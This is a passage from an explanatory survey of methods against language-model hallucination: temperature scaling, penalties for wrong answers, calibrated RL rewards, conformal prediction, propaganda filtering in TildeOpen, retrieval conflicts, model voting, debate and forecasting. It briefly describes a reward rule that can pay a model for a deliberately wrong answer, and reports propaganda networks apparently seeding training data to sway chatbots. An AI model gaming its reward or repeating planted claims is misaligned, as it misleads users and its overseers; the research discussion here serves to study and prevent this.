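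The raw figure often needs correcting. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides every logit by the same number $T$ before converting the logits to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of answer *i*. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a $T$ below 1 makes them less equal. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest average penalty, −ln *p*, on a calibration set, questions with known answers that they kept out of training. If $T$ is 2, the difference of 3 becomes 1.5, and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%.

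In a true-or-false check, temperature scaling can't move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other. Take a model whose answers are right 90% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and 50% of the time when its confidence is 30%. It needs a shift as well as a change of scale. Terven and colleagues used a correction that allows both:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$$

When β = 0, this is temperature scaling with $T$ = 1/α. Setting α to 1.3 and β to 1.1 would correct the model in the example almost exactly.

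They fitted α and β on 500 TriviaQA questions. On new questions from the same dataset, the Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, but the ROC AUC stayed at 0.779. The correction improved the model's calibration but not its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### A penalty for wrong answers

To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues proposed the deduction of *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.75, a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns none and an error costs 3. (Their preprint prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can expect

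$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it can expect 0.2 points, so it should answer.

Some human exams deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want each benchmark question to state its penalty for a wrong answer, because a hidden penalty makes it hard for developers to agree on how cautious a model should be. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence on developers who compete on the main benchmarks. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

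*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of this work, gives an example of the harm. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. When the questions include the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate of the two.

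The mainstream benchmarks don't appear to have adopted the proposal. The *Nature* article still describes the vast majority of popular evaluations as grading answers right or wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a smaller evaluation of retrieval products, does use the penalty. It deducts 4 points for an error, equivalent to a threshold of 80%, but the products aren't told this. It therefore measures how cautious they are by default, not whether they can adjust to a stated penalty. Default caution is worth measuring, since users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

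*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also tested four leading models from 2025. It reports their average scores on SimpleQA with and without a one-point penalty, and the difference between the two is the share of questions they got wrong:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
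| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

The last column shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it would have done better to abstain. Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest right answers but abstained on about half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while the others nearly always guessed. The models abstained more when told that the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

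For newer models, the blog Live in the Future reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. These rates are also percentages of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. The figures are second-hand and only a rough guide, but they suggest that the problem persists and that models still differ widely.

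Kalai and colleagues then added an agreement check. Each model answered twice and judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they weren't. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. An ordinary leaderboard, which counts only right answers, would score GPT-5 lower with the check. With a stated penalty of one point per wrong answer, the check raised the scores of all four models.

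### Training with a scoring rule

Developers can also build the scoring into training. In reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing always pays. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

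where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with 80% confidence scores −0.64, and a wrong answer with no confidence scores 0. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The first term grows as the model's answers get better, and the second is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. The reward therefore encourages both accuracy and calibration.

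Some scoring rules can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is why Damani and colleagues avoided the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining. Under that penalty, a model that gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and reports 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which scores 0. With the Brier penalty, an answer given with accurate confidence never has a negative expected reward.

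*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that Damani's reward is closely related to Kalai's rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1−*t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and the system answers only when its stated confidence exceeds *t*. This is Kalai's rule with every score multiplied by 1−*t*, and averaging it over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives half of Damani's reward. A model trained this way should be useful to people with different thresholds, because each can apply their own to the stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

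Another approach is to state the required accuracy in the question and train the model to decide whether to answer. Earlier researchers tried this with Kalai's penalties, but their model hardly changed its behaviour when the target changed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the training procedure normalizes rewards. For each question, the procedure samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

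When half the responses in a group are right and half are wrong, the model gets the same signal whatever the penalty. If the penalty is 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and normalizing them within the group leaves them unchanged. If the penalty is 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so they also become 1 and −1. The size of the penalty affects the signal only in groups that also include abstentions, which were rare.

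He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually reduced the largest penalties during training so that they wouldn't outweigh the rest. When they then raised the accuracy target from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions across eight benchmarks to abstaining on 49%. The accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points below the target. This model was about as well calibrated as one trained with Damani's reward. At 30 billion parameters, He and colleagues' method produced a less overconfident model than Damani's did.

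### Training a model or filtering its answers

Instead of changing the model that answers, developers can add a component that decides which answers to release. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Their filter releases an answer if its corrected true-or-false confidence is above the threshold. Their selector works in the same way, but they first trained it on 8,000 of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong. They also trained the answering model itself by reinforcement learning, in four versions. They tested everything on TriviaQA and on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%:

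| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, of those answered | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered one and a half times as many questions as the filter and made fewer errors. At the higher threshold, the filter released only two answers out of 2,000, making it almost useless. Training all three copies of the selector took under two hours, compared with almost 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs.

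Those runs were inconclusive because repeated runs of the same version varied too much to show which version was better. An analysis by He and colleagues suggests one possible reason. In Terven and colleagues' scoring, a right answer is always worth one point more than a wrong one, so a group of responses without abstentions contains no information about the threshold. Terven and colleagues note this but haven't shown that it caused the variation.

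The results on NQ-Open suggest that a correction may fail on unfamiliar questions. At a threshold of 65%, no more than about 35% of the released answers should be wrong. The filter met this standard on TriviaQA, where 23% were wrong, but not on NQ-Open, where 63% were. Grading errors account for part of the NQ-Open result. A person reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting those cases brought the selector's NQ-Open score close to zero, but it still wasn't clearly better than never answering.

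### How a model commits to an answer

A model may try to answer a question it can't answer, even though its internal state contains information that could have led it to abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared two logits just before a model wrote its first word: the highest for a token that begins an answer, and the highest for a token that begins an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to give the type of response with the higher logit.

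The difference between these logits was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the logits still favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network. They tuned the gates so that the model tended to answer the answerable questions and abstain on the rest. Then they applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. Gates on irrelevant components moved under this pressure, while typically about 5% resisted it. The components that promote answering were mostly in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

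Strengthening the late components by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. So the models became more cautious without becoming better at telling the two kinds of question apart. A small classifier that used the components' activity made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the comparison of logits did, and cut unnecessary abstentions to 12.7%.

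The components' roles are less clear-cut than their names imply, since removing the ones that promote answering made the models abstain less often. The study covers only questions that have no answer or whose supporting text is missing, not questions that the model answers wrongly because it has learned a falsehood. Such a model may contain no sign of the error. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary truth probe classified most of the plausible planted claims as true.

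### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers and, unlike the other methods, guarantees that the set contains the right one at least as often as the user requires. A system can release the answer when the set has exactly one member and abstain otherwise.

Suppose the user requires 80%, and the calibration set has nine questions.

1. For each question, subtract the probability that the model gave the right answer from 1. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90.
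2. Add one to the number of questions and multiply by 80%, rounding up if necessary. This gives 8, so the cutoff is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60.
3. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is no higher than 0.60, which means every answer with a probability of at least 40%.

If the model assigns a 75% probability to 1932 as the year of a famine and 15% to 1933, the set contains only 1932 and the system answers. If the probabilities are 48% and 44%, the set contains both years and the system abstains.

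This works because, if the new question is of the same kind as the nine, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all ten scores are put in order. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than the cutoff. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the system abstains more often.

Terven and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the sets, not to the answers the system releases. The error rate can be much higher among the released answers. Suppose 20 of 100 sets lack the right answer, and the system releases an answer only when a set has a single member. If only 40 sets have a single member, and all 20 failures are among them, half of the released answers are wrong.

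The guarantee also fails if the new questions differ from the calibration set. Suppose the new questions are about obscure villages, and the model gives the right answer a probability below 40% on half of them. The sets will then miss the right answer on half of the questions instead of at most a fifth, and the system can't detect this without correct answers to some of the new questions. Terven and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they moved their filter, which isn't a conformal method, from TriviaQA to NQ-Open.

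### When the errors are systematic

Calibration and abstention work best on gaps in the training data, where a model's confidence tends to be low and its answers to a repeated question tend to differ. A model that has learned a false claim repeated throughout its corpus may show neither warning sign. For example, a model trained only on newspapers that falsely reported good harvests could answer that the harvest was good every time it was asked.

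*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested an agreement check on a milder version of this problem. The check combined agreement among three answers, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the supplied text. In ten of the test questions, two supplied sources contradicted each other, so the system should have abstained. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tended instead to pick one source and repeat its claim. The check let an answer through on 70% of these questions because the answers were consistent and their wording appeared in the text.

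Telling these two models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all of these errors. But the test was small and used older models, and the prompt contained the contradiction. If censors have removed one of the two accounts before training, a model given the same instruction has no contradiction to notice.

A calibration set can also make a distortion look trustworthy. Suppose 500 of a country's 1,000 districts met their grain quotas, but its newspapers report 900 successes. A model trained on those newspapers gives every district a 90% probability of success. The developers then calibrate it on 100 districts, using the newspapers as the answer key, which lists 90 successes. Ninety of the conformal scores are 0.1 and ten are 0.9. For an 80% guarantee, the cutoff is the 81st-smallest score, 0.1, so every set contains only "success". The system answers for every district and agrees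 with the newspapers 90% of the time, which is above the guarantee, but only half of its answers are correct.

If the developers instead use the inspector's 20 randomly chosen districts, of which 11 met their quotas, the cutoff is the 17th-smallest score, which is 0.9. Every set then contains both "success" and "failure", so the system abstains for every district. Temperature scaling gives a similar result. With the newspapers as the key, the best $T$ is 1 and the confidence stays at 90%. With the inspector's results, the best $T$ is about 11, which lowers the confidence to 55%. Neither method can identify which districts failed, but with independent answers, both stop the system from giving answers with unjustified confidence.

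Training has the same weakness. If developers grade answers against an incorrect answer key, Damani's reward is highest when the model gives the key's incorrect answer with complete confidence.

Even with an accurate answer key, overall calibration can hide a distortion that affects only one subject. On the thousand-question history test, a model that always gives 95% confidence and gets 950 answers right is perfectly calibrated, even if its 50 errors include all 20 questions about the famine. Developers could avoid this by calibrating the model separately on the famine questions, but they would need enough answers about the famine from outside the controlled press.

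## Trials of better evidence

Calibration can lower a model's confidence in a false harvest figure, but finding the true one takes evidence from outside the text that caused the error. Developers can remove suspect text before training, give the model documents along with the question, consult several models, have models argue before a judge, or score a model's forecasts against later events.

Asking a model to check its own answer adds no evidence and can make the answer worse. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by telling them to review their answers for social stereotypes. The models' average scores on eight tests, six of fairness and two of general reasoning, fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points. After the team trained a model on examples of biased answers and their corrections, reviewing raised its average by no more than half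 a point.

### Filtering the training text

TildeOpen is a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde trained on text in 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They began by blocking whole websites in every language, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a large group of sites that spread pro-Russian propaganda.

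The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda, so the team sorted it into 200 clusters using a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

If those documents were of average length, they made up only about 0.2% of the model's training text. But they may have been most of the Russian text about the war in Ukraine, and Churina and colleagues' results suggest that the share of false text on a subject is what matters. Filtering by topic can also catch copied propaganda that a list of websites misses.

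Bergmanis and colleagues say the law required them to exclude the sanctioned sites, but the topic filter was their own choice. In Russia, public opposition to the war can carry a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and the law also restricts what people may publish about LGBT subjects. The team argues that Russian web text on these subjects is one-sided because the law suppresses other views, not because Russians agree.

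They also worried about deliberate attempts to influence language models. They cite reports that the Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data, and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims in about a third of their responses. The small study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found little evidence of such manipulation, so the size of the threat is uncertain.

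The team didn't measure whether the filter changed the model's answers. Training took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, which they say ruled out meaningful comparisons between versions. They also didn't test for political bias, because they found no suitable test for most of the model's languages, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. A trial that needs less computing could follow the method Waight and colleagues used with Llama. Researchers would continue training one copy of a smaller model on filtered Russian text and another on unfiltered Russian text, then compare both copies' answers with independently established facts.

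A filter also depends on its makers' judgment of what is distorted. This one deletes documents by topic, so it could remove an exile's account of the war or a historian's study of the 1932 famine along with the propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some nuances of Russian public discussion. They applied the topic filter only to Russian, arguing that the media in their other languages allow competing views. But one of those languages is Turkish, and critics accuse Turkey's government of controlling much of the press too.

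The best reply is that if the text stays in, the Russian censor's judgment shapes the model instead. Bergmanis and colleagues' main criterion is whether a state punishes people for publishing a view. Anyone can check that without deciding whether the view is correct, which is an advantage over relying on a developer's opinion of what is false. The criterion is a better justification for removing text about the war than for removing everything about history. Publishing the full list of deleted clusters would let outsiders dispute particular ones.

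Even a well-chosen filter removes distorted text and puts nothing in its place. TildeOpen can still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Polish or English text. But if a model's whole corpus came from one controlled press, removing every false report of the harvest could leave it with no reports of the harvest at all.

### Retrieved documents that disagree

Retrieval can fill a gap without retraining the model, but the documents it finds may contradict each other or what the model learned. Schuster and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that, when documents conflict, models tend to favour passages that are more relevant to the question, repeat common information, match what the model learned in training or were written by a language model. The preference for passages that match training is a problem when the training text is distorted, because a model that learned the official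 harvest figure will tend to favour the document that repeats it.

In their own trial, Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred claims from governments and newspapers. The researchers invented the conflicting facts, so this preference didn't depend on what the models had already learned. The models therefore weigh the source of a claim, but favouring governments is a bad rule when the government falsifies the figures.

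Suppose a ministry reports a good harvest, a farmer reports a bad one, and both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If a model assumes that the ministry is right 80% of the time and the farmer 60%, the odds of a good harvest are

$$\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.6/0.4} \approx 2.7 \text{ to } 1$$

or a probability of about 73%. But if the ministry would have announced a good harvest whatever happened, its report is worthless and the probability is only 40%. The model therefore needs to know who controls a source and what they would have published if the facts had been different.

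The right judgment also depends on whether the reports are independent. Four farmers who each saw a bad harvest would outweigh even the trusted ministry, lowering the probability of a good harvest to 44%, but four copies of one farmer's letter should count as one report. Repetition could sway the models in Schuster and colleagues' trial, so they seem to have given copies too much weight.

These results come from invented conflicts, so they don't show how often a deployed system encounters such conflicts or gets them wrong. In Suzgun and colleagues' test of chatbots on same-day news, failing to find the right page was a much bigger problem than misreading it. When documents conflict, a system could report the disagreement and identify who published each version. It could also abstain, which worked in Hintsanen's small test.

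### Votes from several models

A user could also ask models from several companies and take the majority answer. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

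When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Users would most like to consult the most accurate models, but consulting a second one therefore adds the least to the first one's answer.

Shared training text explains only part of this agreement. Some wrong options are more plausible than others. If the answer key is wrong, good models will also agree on an answer that the test marks as an error.

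*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* converts the correlation between models' errors into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent votes would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. The nine models came from seven families, and their average correlation was 0.391 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. That gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

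The vote scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were marked wrong 9% of the time. But the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of those answers may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found a similar result on a subject with firmer answers. In this 2026 benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often failed to select the right answer because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. To choose the best model instead of voting, a user needs a set of questions with independently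 established answers.

Disagreement between models is still a useful warning that a question needs checking. But if all the models learned from the same false reports, adding more models does not remove the limit on juries that share their evidence.

### Debate with judges who disagree

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person or another model judges between them. The judge can weigh their arguments, whereas a vote uses only the models' conclusions. Supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge could settle questions that they couldn't answer alone.

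*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. The study used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Each participant said whether a claim was true, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and then answered again. The debaters and advisers could cite reference documents. Each adviser argued for an assigned side, which had a 50% chance of being correct.

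| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Debate's advantage over an adviser was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points, which could be due to chance), but only because the adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate. The judges' confidence was also better calibrated with debate than with the adviser (Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335).

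The sceptical judges were almost as accurate as the mainstream ones before they heard any arguments, so their beliefs about the pandemic hadn't caused many errors on these claims. The trial is therefore better evidence that debate helps people with opposed views than that it corrects false beliefs.

The single adviser was also easy to outperform, because judges who always followed it would have been right about half the time. A real chatbot is usually right more often than that. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic comparison. They gave 192 people questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it.

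Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, although it improved accuracy on the quarter of questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. If people become more doubtful of all the model's answers, their accuracy has to rise three times as much where the model is wrong as it falls where the model is right for overall accuracy to stay the same. In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong.

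Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to testing a distorted body of belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote specific claims that would seem plausible to someone with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to accept a false claim about US policy on them. About half of the 507 participants started with the false general belief.

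After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started below chance, so random guessing would also have raised its accuracy, to about 50%. When people were asked about a related claim instead of the one they had seen debated, 58.4% answered correctly, which wasn't reliably better than chance.

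Combining several people's votes after they had read a debate did better. Majority votes improved from 43.1% to 62.5%, and votes weighted by confidence improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve the results further.

Carro and colleagues found that debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Among models instructed to hold the false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model told to hold a belief may simply be playing a role, but the beliefs Slocum and colleagues planted in models also often persisted after debate.

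*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers one explanation for mixed results like these. In the trial, a strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

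The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just accepting or summarising them. In those pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from further rounds of argument. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

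A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input. To show that a harvest figure is wrong, the critic also needs evidence the judge can check, such as the railway's count of loaded wagons. If both debaters have learned only from the controlled newspapers and can consult nothing else, the one defending the truth may have no such evidence to offer.

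### Training on outcomes

Forecasts avoid the problem of a falsified answer key, because a censor who decides what newspapers say about this year's harvest can't add next year's foreign grain purchases to a corpus that already exists.

Developers can train a model on forecasting questions that have since been resolved. The model gives a probability for each event, using only information from before the outcome, and the training procedure rewards it for being close to what happened. Suppose a model that trusts official reports gives a 10% chance that a government will buy foreign grain after announcing a good harvest, but such governments actually do so half the time. The model's average Brier penalty is

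$$0.5 \times (0.1-1)^2 + 0.5 \times (0.1-0)^2 = 0.41$$

If the model raised its forecast to 50%, the penalty would fall to 0.25. The training would therefore teach the model to discount the announcements, even though nobody had labelled them false. A developer would have to test separately whether the model would then also discount a newspaper's account of the 1932 harvest.

Rewarding models for accurate predictions only works if someone outside the censor's control records the outcome. If the question is what harvest the ministry will announce next year, the model that best predicts the ministry's figures earns the reward, even if those figures are false. Foreign ports' records of grain shipments would be a better source.

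Another danger is that a question's outcome may already be in the model's training text or in a document that the system retrieves, so the model can get a high reward by remembering or copying it. Developers can avoid this by using questions whose outcomes are still unknown, but then they have to wait for the results. They also need many questions, because a small test can't distinguish good calibration from a moderate error. Even if a perfectly calibrated model gives a 70% probability to each of 100 unrelated events, the number that happen will typically be anywhere from 61 to 79.

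In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a tournament on Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events. A win is good evidence that an AI forecaster can compete with skilled people, but weaker evidence that AI forecasters are better in general. If 10 of 100 equally good entrants were AI systems, an AI would win 10% of the time. A high rank also doesn't show how well a system would do on subjects where most of the available news is controlled.

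This feedback isn't directly available for most historical judgments, because no future event will reveal exactly how many people died in a particular village in 1933. Some historical questions can be turned into forecasts, though. Before an archive opens, for instance, a model could predict the contents of its death registers. That would test the model's judgment of the past against records it hadn't seen, although officials may have falsified those too. This method can't resolve questions about what would have happened under a different policy.

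Forecasts can't test answers to moral questions either. A developer could ask a model to forecast how many people in a future survey will say that industrialisation justified the famine, but the result would only show how well the model predicts opinion, not whether those people were right.

### What each correction needs

The corrections need different outside resources, and their effects on gaps and distortions also differ:

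| Correction | Effect on a gap | Effect on a distortion | Outside resource needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Doesn't fill it and may create a new one | Removes false or one-sided text, but doesn't add the truth | Knowledge of who controlled the text, and honest text on the same subject |
| Retrieval | Fills it if the search finds the missing fact | Helps if the model gives more weight to the accurate document | Documents the censor didn't control, and information about their origins |
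| Several models | Helps if enough of the models know the fact | Helps if most of the models didn't learn the same falsehood | Models with different evidence |
| Debate | Helps if a debater has the missing fact | Helps if a debater can give the judge a reason to reject the falsehood | Evidence for the debaters, and a judge who can check it |
| Training on outcomes | Improves estimates of similar events, but rarely supplies a particular past fact | Can teach the model which reports to discount | Later events, recorded by someone independent |
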